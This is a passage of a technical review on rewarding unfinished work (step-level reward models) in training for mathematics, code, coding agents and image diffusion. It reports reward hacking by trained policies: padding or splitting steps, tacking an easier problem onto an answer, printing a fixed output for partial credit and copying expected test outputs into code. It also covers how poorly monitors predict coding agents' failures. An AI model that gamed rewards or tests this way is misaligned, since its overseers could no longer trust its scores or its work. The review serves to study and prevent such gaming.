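where $y$ is 1 if the final verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. If one step in five is wrong, the first term is 0.32. Splitting the four correct steps into nine raises it to 0.36, although the mathematics is the same. After 80 updates the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270 it took 39 steps over the same problem, with separate steps for remarks such as that $97_b$ "is another number in base b". The answer was 70 both times.

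The most damaging case occurred when Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict, without using step scores. The policy learned to add a second, easier problem after its answer. One task asked how many minutes a walk would take, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by a number and gave the result as another answer. The reward model graded the matrix problem and gave the solution 1.0. With the two reward models that checked steps, training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero.

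A format rule stopped this by allowing a reward only if the solution had one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer. With the rule in place, training with a reward model that explained its judgement of each step before giving a verdict raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. Training on known answers reached 43.9%. This result does not show that scores for unfinished work are safe to optimise, because the reward model was given complete solutions and the reward was its verdict on the whole solution.

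Using the reward model's judgements of individual steps as well as its verdict on the whole solution could help. A method that reinforced only the steps judged correct in accepted solutions, and discouraged only those judged incorrect in rejected ones, averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The reward model found few mistakes in very long solutions, so nearly every step of an accepted solution was reinforced.

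### Telling the two causes apart

To tell wrong scores from wrong aggregation, one can ask whether the behaviour would still pay if every step score were accurate.

| What the policy learned | How the scores became a reward | Would accurate scores prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding filler steps (Gao and colleagues) | Sum | No |
| Planning without solving (Cheng and colleagues) | Sum | No |
| Writing the solution as one step (Cheng and colleagues) | Lowest score, minus an average for each step | No |
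| Splitting steps (Rahman and colleagues) | Share of correct steps | No |
| Merging steps (Rahman and colleagues) | Divided by the number of steps, minus an average for each step | Only for wrong solutions |
| Writing nothing, or one empty sentence (Cheng and colleagues, Tiwari and colleagues) | Lowest score | Only if the scores measure success |
| Elaborate but wrong reasoning (Tiwari and colleagues) | Last score | Yes |
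| Adding an easier problem (Rahman and colleagues) | Verdict on the whole output | Yes |

Tiwari and colleagues saw the elaborate reasoning in a second run, which used a Skywork reward model that estimates the probability of success. They used only its score after the last step, so adding steps could not raise the reward by itself. The reward still rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%.

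To find out how much of the gain was style, the researchers had the solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.64 with training, then fell to 0.47 after the rewording. They attribute 43% of the gain to style. The rest came from the content of the solutions, but accuracy was so low that much of this content probably scored well despite being wrong.

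### Potential-based shaping

Summing the changes in score is an old idea in reinforcement learning. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a system learning to ride a bicycle extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward indefinitely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such problems.

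Let $s$ be the current state, which for a written solution is the problem plus the prefix, and let $s'$ be the state after the next step. A *potential* $\Phi(s)$ is any number attached to a state, such as an estimate of how promising it is. The extra reward for a step is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that training applies to future rewards, often 1 for language models. Over a solution with $n$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

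$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential of every finished solution is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on the problem but not on the solution, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

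In the earlier example, the steps with filler earn 0, 0 and 0.4, and ending the solution earns −0.9, for a total of −0.5. Without filler, the steps earn 0.4 and the ending again earns −0.9, so the total is the same. It is also the same when the potential is inaccurate. If the reward model wrongly rates a nonsensical step at 0.99, that step earns 0.49, but the ending then earns −0.99. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a solution can still contain individual steps with positive rewards. However, no policy can raise its total by going round in a loop.

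Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other extra reward for moving between states, apart from rescaling the original reward, may change which policy is best. The guarantee therefore depends on details that step-reward systems often get wrong:

- **The end must have a potential of zero.** *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. If the finished solution keeps its score, as in the sum of 0.4 above, the total is that score minus a constant. Filler still earns nothing, but a wrong solution with an inflated final score does. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), for example, the extra rewards add up to the reward model's score for the final response.
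- **Losses must count as much as gains.** Suppose a system rewards only improvements. A policy that lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2 with a deliberate error, then corrects the error, earns 0.3 and can do it again. This is the written equivalent of riding in circles.
- **Nothing may alter the terms before they cancel.** Subtracting an average from every step's reward makes the total depend on the number of steps. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a tool-using language model for changes in the correctness of trial answers, therefore treats the theorem as an argument for its design but not as a guarantee. It normalises rewards within groups of attempts, and the trial answers only approximate a state's value.
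- **There must be a genuine reward to preserve.** The extra rewards add the same amount to every solution. If they are the only rewards, all policies are equally good and there is nothing to learn.

Many systems don't attempt to meet these conditions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which uses rewards written by a language model, explicitly states that it does not offer the guarantee. It warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best.

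The theorem also does not cover how training reaches the best policy. A misleading potential can steer a policy towards bad steps for a long time, and a real training run may stop before the policy recovers.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues build on the idea of a potential, but they want step rewards to change what the policy learns. They measure each step's progress with a separate solver, which they call the *prover*. Each step of the policy $\pi$ receives the effective reward

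$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s, a).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after taking step $a$ from prefix $s$. The second term, $A^{\mu}$, is the step's progress, defined as the change in the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ is the weight on this term.

The prover has to differ from the policy. Training already compares each step's result with what the policy would usually achieve from the same prefix, so the ordinary update includes the policy's own progress. Adding that progress again only makes the update larger.

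Unlike potential-based shaping, this method credits a step only with its own progress. If it also added the changes from later steps, the total would equal the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the current prefix. That chance is the same whichever step the policy takes next, so the choice of prover would make no difference on average. Counting only the immediate change lets the choice of prover matter, but it loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so a step that helps the prover and hurts the policy can earn a reward.

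According to Setlur and colleagues' analysis, the prover's success rate should therefore vary a lot between the steps the policy might take, and the prover's ranking of those steps should not conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success.

One way to build such a prover is to give the policy several attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. Suppose a policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 15% after another, a gap of 10 points. With four attempts the success rates are 19% and 48%, a gap of 29 points. With 32 attempts they are 81% and 99%, and the gap shrinks to 19 points. In the experiments, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

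The researchers tested the method on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search that scored steps on both success and progress was at least 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It also matched the accuracy of beam search on success estimates alone with about an eighth of the computation. To explain this, the researchers give an example in which one step starts from a strong prefix and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a weaker prefix and raises it by 0.20. A search that can keep only two prefixes and ranks them by success alone keeps the first step and drops the second.

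Adding progress rewards made the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies more than 7% more accurate than training with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. The smallest model was the best prover for both, even though each policy overtook it within a few updates. The policies trained on progress also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's success probability instead of progress, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

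These experiments always rewarded the correct answer as well, so they don't test whether progress rewards are safe on their own. The progress scores also come from a trained reward model, so they can be wrong, just as its scores for the solution so far can be.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

In its 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into small steps. It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. And a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, while retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole training process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking answers and guiding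 search.

Other researchers have run into the first two problems. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward on algebra and logic problems. The researchers split solutions into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and scored the steps using judge models, fixed rules or the policy's uncertainty. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes. A reward that was plausible for one task usually didn't suit the other.

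The third reason has held up only in part. Every PURE run that used step scores alone ended in reward hacking, as DeepSeek would have predicted, but adding a small share of checkable answers usually prevented it without retraining the reward model. These successes involve policies of at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than R1, and they leave open whether step scores justify the extra computation. Cheng and colleagues report that step scores reached the same accuracy with about 30% as many training updates, but that figure doesn't include the computation needed to score every step.

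## Incomplete code and unfinished programming tasks

Software can run a finished program against tests, which makes code seem easier to score than mathematics. But half a program usually won't run, or runs without doing anything useful, so tests can't show whether it is any good. In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) note that systems that complete code fragments therefore tend to reward similarity to a reference solution. To find out whether a partial program is any good, someone has to finish it and test the result.

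### Labelling lines by whether the program can still pass

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, an early attempt from the technology company ByteDance, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to score a program after every line. They labeled each prefix using the hard-label method from mathematics, but with more rollouts. The policy completed the prefix 20 times, and they ran each resulting program against the problem's tests. The prefix got the label +1 if any of the 20 programs passed every test, and −1 otherwise.

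A typical program in Dai and colleagues' data had 17 lines, so labelling every line separately could take 340 completions. They used binary search instead, checking the prefix that ends at the middle line, then moving to the later half if any completion passed and to the earlier half if none did. It takes at most five checks, or 100 completions, to find the first line where no completion passes. Lines before it get +1, and that line and all later ones get −1.

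A good label does not mean that the program is likely to succeed. If the policy succeeds from a prefix only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 completions passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A prefix with a 20% success rate has a 0.99 chance of getting a good label, and one with a 1% success rate still has a 0.18 chance. The reward model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its score and the label, so its ideal score is the average label for similar prefixes, which is zero when the success rate is about 3.4%. A positive score therefore means only that the policy would succeed from that prefix more than about once in 30 attempts.

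Binary search also assumes that if a prefix fails the check, every longer prefix would fail too. This is true when no continuation can make the program correct, but 20 failed samples can't prove that none can. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after line 8, and line 9 contains the key idea and raises the rate to 60%. There is a 36% chance that all 20 samples from line 8 fail, in which case the search labels line 9 and everything after it as bad without checking them.

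One of the paper's examples may show this kind of noise. In a program for finding a safe password, the bad labels begin at a line that only names a new function, which seems unlikely to be a fatal mistake. The trained reward model gave that line 0.87 and the next one 0.93, then dropped to −0.69 at the line after that, where the program starts testing passwords. Because the reward model was trained on many other programs, its scores may locate the error better than the label does.

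### How the policy exploited the line scores

Dai and colleagues added the line scores to the ordinary test reward, which is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy learned to write extra lines, as policies do in mathematics when training adds up step scores. With a weight of 0.25 on the line scores, a failing program with 40 lines that score 0.9 each would receive 9 points, compared with the 1 point for passing the tests.

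The researchers responded by dividing each line's score by the number of lines, so that the total became an average. The policy could still raise the average by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code and can't break a program, so the researchers gave comments a neutral label of 0.

Suppose the first four lines of a ten-line program score +1 and the other six score −1, for an average of −0.2. Inserting ten comments after the fourth line would raise the average to 0.4 if each comment scored +1, but only to −0.1 if each scored a neutral 0. Neutral comments therefore still help a mostly bad program by diluting its negative scores, although they now hurt a mostly good one. The neutral label also doesn't cover harmless code, such as an unused variable. Rewarding changes in the score, as in potential-based shaping, would remove the benefit of adding either comments or harmless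 code.

The weights limit how much the line scores can distort the reward. Dai and colleagues used 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for programs that passed. Since the average line score lies between −1 and 1, a failing program can receive at most 0.25 and a passing one receives at least 0.975. Masud and colleagues similarly advise in their survey that rewards for intermediate steps should supplement the final tests and stay consistent with them.

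### Small gains that depend on the training data

Dai and colleagues used the line scorer to reward each line and to initialize the value model, which predicts the final reward during training. The table shows the share of 612 LiveCodeBench problems solved in one attempt, averaged over ten attempts per problem. Doubao-Lite is ByteDance's own model.

| Use of the line scorer | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
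|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Starting point for the value model | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Reward for each line | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Most of Qwen's gain came without rewarding the policy for line scores. This approach is also safer, because the value model keeps learning from actual rewards and the policy is not rewarded for output that the value model scores highly. On the hardest problems, accuracy stayed between 1% and 3% with every method. The line scorer helped with programs longer than about 100 tokens, but had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones.

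The gains also depended on which programs the line scorer was trained on. With Doubao-Lite, three of the four training sets led to a policy that scored below the 28.2% reached without a line scorer.

| Programs used to train the line scorer | Number | Share of bad labels | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 838,000 | 44% | 26.9% |
| All except those for problems where no attempt had a good prefix | 630,000 | 24% | 27.8% |
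| Only those for problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 28% | 26.9% |
| Only failing programs with a good prefix | 352,000 | 13% | 29.8% |

Dai and colleagues suggest that when every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, the reward model learns little except to memorise the problem. This can't be the whole explanation, since keeping only problems with mixed results didn't help. Many programs for those problems still have the same label on every line. The successful training set contains only programs that start well and then go wrong, so the reward model has to learn where each program goes wrong.

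The 29.8% figure is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best of four results on the benchmark used to compare them. However, the researchers also trained Qwen on this kind of training set, and the gain was larger.

### Labels from altered lines

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, obtained line labels without rollouts. They started from correct reference programs and had a stronger language model rewrite one line at a time, either to change what the line did or to preserve it. They then compiled and tested the altered program, labeling the new line positive if the program passed every test and negative otherwise. During training, the reward model received the program only up to that line.

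Altered-line labels measure whether a line works with one particular ending. Suppose a reference program starts a counter at 0 and returns it at the end. If the altered line starts the counter at 1, the tests fail and the label is negative. But a policy could still finish the program correctly by returning the counter minus 1, so a rollout label could be positive. Altered-line labels are therefore stricter than rollout labels, and they don't depend on how well the policy can compensate for an earlier mistake.

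These labels depend on the tests. Ye and colleagues found that some faulty lines passed all the tests in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, so they had a language model write more tests. Weak tests are also a problem for rollout labels, because a prefix is labeled good if just one completion passes, even by luck.

The resulting reward model classified 76% of held-out examples correctly. It classified only 65% of the bad lines correctly, compared with 84% of the good ones, so it would wrongly flag one or two lines in a correct ten-line program.

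Training with the line-level reward model changed single-attempt accuracy very little. On 100 MBPP problems, a 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ model went from 18.0% to 18.7%. A reward model trained on the same data but applied only to finished programs raised accuracy to 20.1%. With 80 attempts at each problem, the model solved 63.8% of problems with line rewards, 60.3% without reinforcement learning and 57.9% with rewards for finished programs only. Line rewards seem to have preserved more variety in the solutions, but the lead over the original model is only three or four problems.

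### Finished programs that fail

Unlike an unfinished program, a finished program that fails its tests has no continuation that could make it pass, so its success probability is zero. Developers may still want to give it partial credit, because a policy that almost never succeeds would otherwise get almost no reward to learn from.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, gave partial credit while training Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a language in which it initially solved only 11% of problems. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0".

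| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Partial credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| Partial credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The drop on Codeforces, a source of competition problems, is stronger evidence than the difference on LiveCodeBench. Much of the LiveCodeBench difference could be chance, because two other runs listed with ordinary rewards and the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

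A reward of 0.2 can distract a policy from earning 1 because an honest attempt, which can also earn the 0.2, may crash and earn nothing. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and crashes with probability $c$, its average reward is $p + 0.2(1-p-c)$, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. The honest attempt is better only if $p > c/4$. For example, a policy whose programs crash 60% of the time would have to solve more than 15% of problems.

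Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem. The policy tended to copy the expected outputs into its code. Both experiments rewarded a property that a program can have without being any closer to correct. Dai and colleagues' line scores can also reward a failing program, but only for lines that the reward model predicts can still lead to a correct one.

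### Coding agents part-way through a task

A coding agent works on a repository, an existing collection of files. It reads and edits code and runs commands, often for dozens of turns, and the task counts as solved if its changes pass hidden tests. Partway through, the code may run without errors even though the agent has not yet edited anything. A monitor that scores unfinished runs could save a lot of computation by stopping those that are going to fail.

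Some published monitors have a reported AUROC (the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one) of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can reach such figures without looking at the run. In its example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same score, so it does no better than chance at telling a task's successful attempts from its failed ones.

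A decision to stop and try again is a choice between two attempts at the same task, but more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual figure are between runs of different tasks or different models. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the comparisons were limited to attempts by the same model at the same task. The table shows results for about 80,000 runs by Llama-3 models.

| Turns observed | Runs that got this far | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
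|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For a much stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task figure stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, also measured progress on the same runs in tokens. Accuracy within a task was at chance after 20,000 tokens. It rose to 0.54 after 40,000, when 69% of runs were still going, and to 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% were. By 20,000 tokens, 88% of the runs had executed a test, so a lack of testing alone doesn't explain the low accuracy.

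Better methods didn't solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, so recognising difficult tasks gave it no advantage. It scored 0.50 at 20,000 tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and matched its reported accuracy on complete runs, but their version's same-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51. They also tried to predict the outcome from the agent's internal activations, and the results averaged 0.51 for both models they tested.

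Stronger agents' failures were harder to predict. Across 17 models, same-task accuracy fell as capability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The figures for individual models are rough because each model had only about 60 pairs of runs on average. The trend is plausible, though, because weak agents often fail in obvious ways, such as repeating the same command.

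The current run also added almost nothing to forecasts of success. A forecast from the model's other attempts at the same task had a Brier score of 0.103. A forecast from the current run alone scored 0.211, and combining the two gave 0.103.

Agents can greatly overestimate their own chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to estimate their chances before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the agent started tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

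Research agents that search the web show a similar delay. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that an agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete, and 0.85 at the end. They attribute the delay to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence in a search it later drops is little help in predicting the final answer. A coding agent that gives up on one explanation of a bug and tries another may be hard to predict for the same reason.

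One way to avoid scoring unfinished work is to wait until the run ends. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains a process reward model for coding agents but applies it only to completed runs, scoring the whole sequence of searching, editing and testing against written criteria. The model can then give partial credit by scoring a failed run higher if it got closer to the faulty code. This approach doesn't save the computation needed to finish the run.

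### Stopping and restarting runs

Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs to test what happens when a system acts on the scores. After 20,000 tokens, the system stopped the lower-scoring half of the runs and replaced each with another attempt at the same task. Together, the two attempts could use at most 75,000 tokens. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Agent software and model | Never restart | Restart the lower-scoring half | Restart the same share at random |
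|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Restarting lowered the success rate in every case. The new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the repository again. In 216 of 224 combinations of model, token limit and stopping rule, letting the run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens. Seven combinations were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 percentage points but used more tokens.

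Using the scores to decide which runs to restart beat restarting runs at random for two of the four agents, by up to two percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from stopping fewer runs on easy tasks, where an interruption is most likely to stop a run that would have succeeded. Choosing the weaker attempts within a task changed the result by between −0.11 and +0.24 points. A study that compared its monitor only with random restarts could have reported the overall gain as a success.

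Information about difficulty is more useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. In a replay by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues with a budget of two million tokens, an agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, and 162 when the system favoured tasks that had been easy for another model and needed few tokens to attempt. In a similar replay with a second model, adding a monitor that stopped runs after five turns didn't help. On average, the agent solved between 0.6 and 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

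The same researchers then simulated better monitors to see how accurate one would have to be to help. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. For Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets of up to 10 million tokens.

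The FailFast–RestartSmart system (2026) has had more success. Srinivasan and colleagues report that it used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens when set to stop no more than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, and it is trained partly on how many tests pass during a run.

The monitor's developers also tried a false-alarm rate of 25% with Qwen3.6-27B, meaning the monitor would stop about a quarter of the runs that were going to succeed. Without interruption, the model solved 66.6% of tasks. Restarting stopped runs from scratch gave a success rate of 66.8%, and restarting them with their edits kept raised it to 71.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the unfinished work.

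## Scoring previews of half-denoised images

Most image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both predict the finished image at every step, which provides a rough preview of the result. Developers usually score this preview with a reward model trained on finished images. Early in the process, however, the preview can differ greatly from the final image.

### From noise to a preview

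To train a diffusion model, developers compress each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a *latent*, and mix it with random noise:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions at timestep $t$. The model receives the noisy latent $x_t$, the timestep and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the noise. Generation then runs in the other direction:

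1. Start with a latent that is pure noise.
2. Have the model predict the noise in the current latent.
3. Remove part of the predicted noise. Some methods also add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically a few dozen times.
5. Decode the final latent into pixels.

A *one-step preview* removes all the predicted noise at once. If $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, the preview is

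$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}.$$

Flow-matching models predict a direction of change, $v_\theta$, instead of the noise, and their preview is $x_t - \sigma_t v_\theta$. As Guimarães and Perona (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, the generator computes these predictions anyway, so a preview takes little computation beyond decoding and scoring it.

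Substituting the first formula into the second shows how far the preview is from the clean latent:

$$\hat{x}_0 - x_0 = \frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta).$$

The preview's error is about half the error in the predicted noise late in the process, when $\alpha_t = 0.9$ and $\sigma_t \approx 0.44$. Early on, when $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and $\sigma_t \approx 0.995$, the preview's error is about ten times the error in the predicted noise.

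### Two separate errors

Developers score the preview because most available reward functions are designed for clean images, as *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The alternative is to train a new reward model for noisy images.

The first error comes from a distribution shift, because early previews are much blurrier than the pictures in the reward model's training data. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore describes scores on decoded previews as unreliable at high noise.

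The second error would remain even if the reward model judged blurred pictures perfectly. Many finished images are compatible with the same noisy latent, and the preview approximates their average. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the mistake as scoring this average image instead of averaging the scores of the possible finished images.

Suppose a noisy latent is equally likely to become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, and either picture would score 0.9. The preview blends the two cats and scores only 0.2. A second latent is certain to become a picture that scores 0.5, and its preview also scores 0.5. A system that keeps the latent with the higher-scoring preview would discard the first one, even though it would produce the better image.

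The difference between the average score and the score of the average is known as the *Jensen gap*. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives a limit on it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] - r(\mathbb{E}[x_0]) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma).$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the possible images, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the reward can change. In the example, the gap is 0.7. The limit on the gap shrinks as the possible images become more alike, so scoring the preview is more reasonable late in denoising. The formula rarely gives a usable number, because $L$ is generally unknown for a neural reward model. The preview's score can also be too high, if a reward model favors smooth pictures and scores the blend above either cat.

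Preview scores can fail even without blur. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) tested one-step predictions on simple two-dimensional data, not images, and found that the resulting estimates of the final reward were essentially random at high noise.

Many newer generators are deterministic, so each noisy latent leads to exactly one finished image. The second error remains even then. If the generator will produce the left-facing cat, the correct score is the score of that image, but the preview still averages over every image compatible with the latent.

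### When preview scores become informative

In an early analysis, *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model of the same name on about 137,000 comparisons of finished images, then used it to score previews during a 40-step denoising process. Up to step 15, all the previews scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, good images began to stand out, but the scores did not yet clearly show which would turn out well. After step 30, good and bad images were generally distinguishable. These boundaries are approximate because the published example follows a single prompt from several random starts. Even on finished images, ImageReward's scores matched human preferences only 65.1% of the time, about as often as annotators agreed with each other.

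Newer generators settle the content of an image early. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how well previews matched their prompts. The match rose steeply at first, then began to level off after about 11% of the process for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then, the previews already showed the main layout. These results are averages, so they do not show that the scores rank competing images correctly.

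*Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) compared preview scores with final scores over 1,000 prompts, using a four-step process. After two steps, the correlation was 0.68 for PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences, and 0.72 for CLIP. After three steps, it was 0.84 for PickScore and 0.88 for CLIP. The toy model of early rejection, which assumes no foresight, gives almost the same values: 0.71 after two steps and 0.87 after three. The match may be a coincidence, but correlations of this size are weak evidence of foresight, especially as they appear to pool different prompts.

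A high correlation can also hide a consistent bias. In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on clean images misranked previews taken 60% of the way through denoising, scoring simple, cartoonish pictures with strong edges above pictures whose fine detail had not yet appeared. Selecting images by these scores would make the results more cartoonish. Yu and colleagues addressed both errors by retraining the reward models on previews labelled with the score of the finished image. They used the retrained models up to step 21 of 35 and the originals from step 28.

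### Why SPO leaves out the noisiest quarter

In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use scores on unfinished images to train the diffusion model itself. Their method, SPO, samples four slightly less noisy versions of the same noisy latent. A reward model scores the four, and training makes the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Generation then continues from one of the four, chosen at random.

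SPO's reward model is a version of PickScore that Liang and colleagues retrained on images with added noise, and it takes the preview and the timestep as input. They still make no comparisons in the noisiest quarter of the process, because they consider those images too hard to compare. The table shows the results of including that quarter, and of using the original PickScore instead. The policy was Stable Diffusion 1.5. Higher is better on every measure.

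| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| SPO without the noisiest quarter | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |
| SPO on the whole process | 19.77 | 22.72 | −0.45 | 5.11 |
| SPO with the original PickScore | 20.28 | 23.09 | −0.30 | 5.41 |

Training that included the noisiest quarter gave worse results on all four measures than no training. Training with the original PickScore gave worse results on three, including PickScore itself. In both cases, many of the comparisons used for training were probably wrong.

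Leaving out the noisiest quarter of the steps has a drawback, because the image's layout forms during those steps. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* trained the same policy in a similar way, using a reward model that scores noisy latents directly. Training only on the noisiest part raised the PickScore from 20.56 to 21.54, while training only on the rest raised it to 21.02. The early steps are evidently worth training on if the scores are good enough.

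### Too blurred early, too alike late

In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe early blur as one of two problems with scoring unfinished images. They studied Show-o, which fills in an image piece by piece over 18 stages, unlike an ordinary diffusion model. Its early images are blurred because much of each one is still missing.

They compared two ways of choosing among 20 candidates. One scored only the finished images, and the other scored the candidates at every stage and continued from the best. Both used a judge model to check whether the image matched the prompt. The table shows results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images have the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Without selection, Show-o scored 53%.

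| Images scored | Judge without extra training | Judge after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Finished images only | 61% | 63% |
| Images at every stage | 53% | 55% |

To fine-tune the judge on unfinished images, Guo and colleagues gave each image a hard label based on four completions, as is done in mathematics. Fine-tuning improved results by only two points. They conclude that early images are too blurred to judge and that late ones are too alike to rank.

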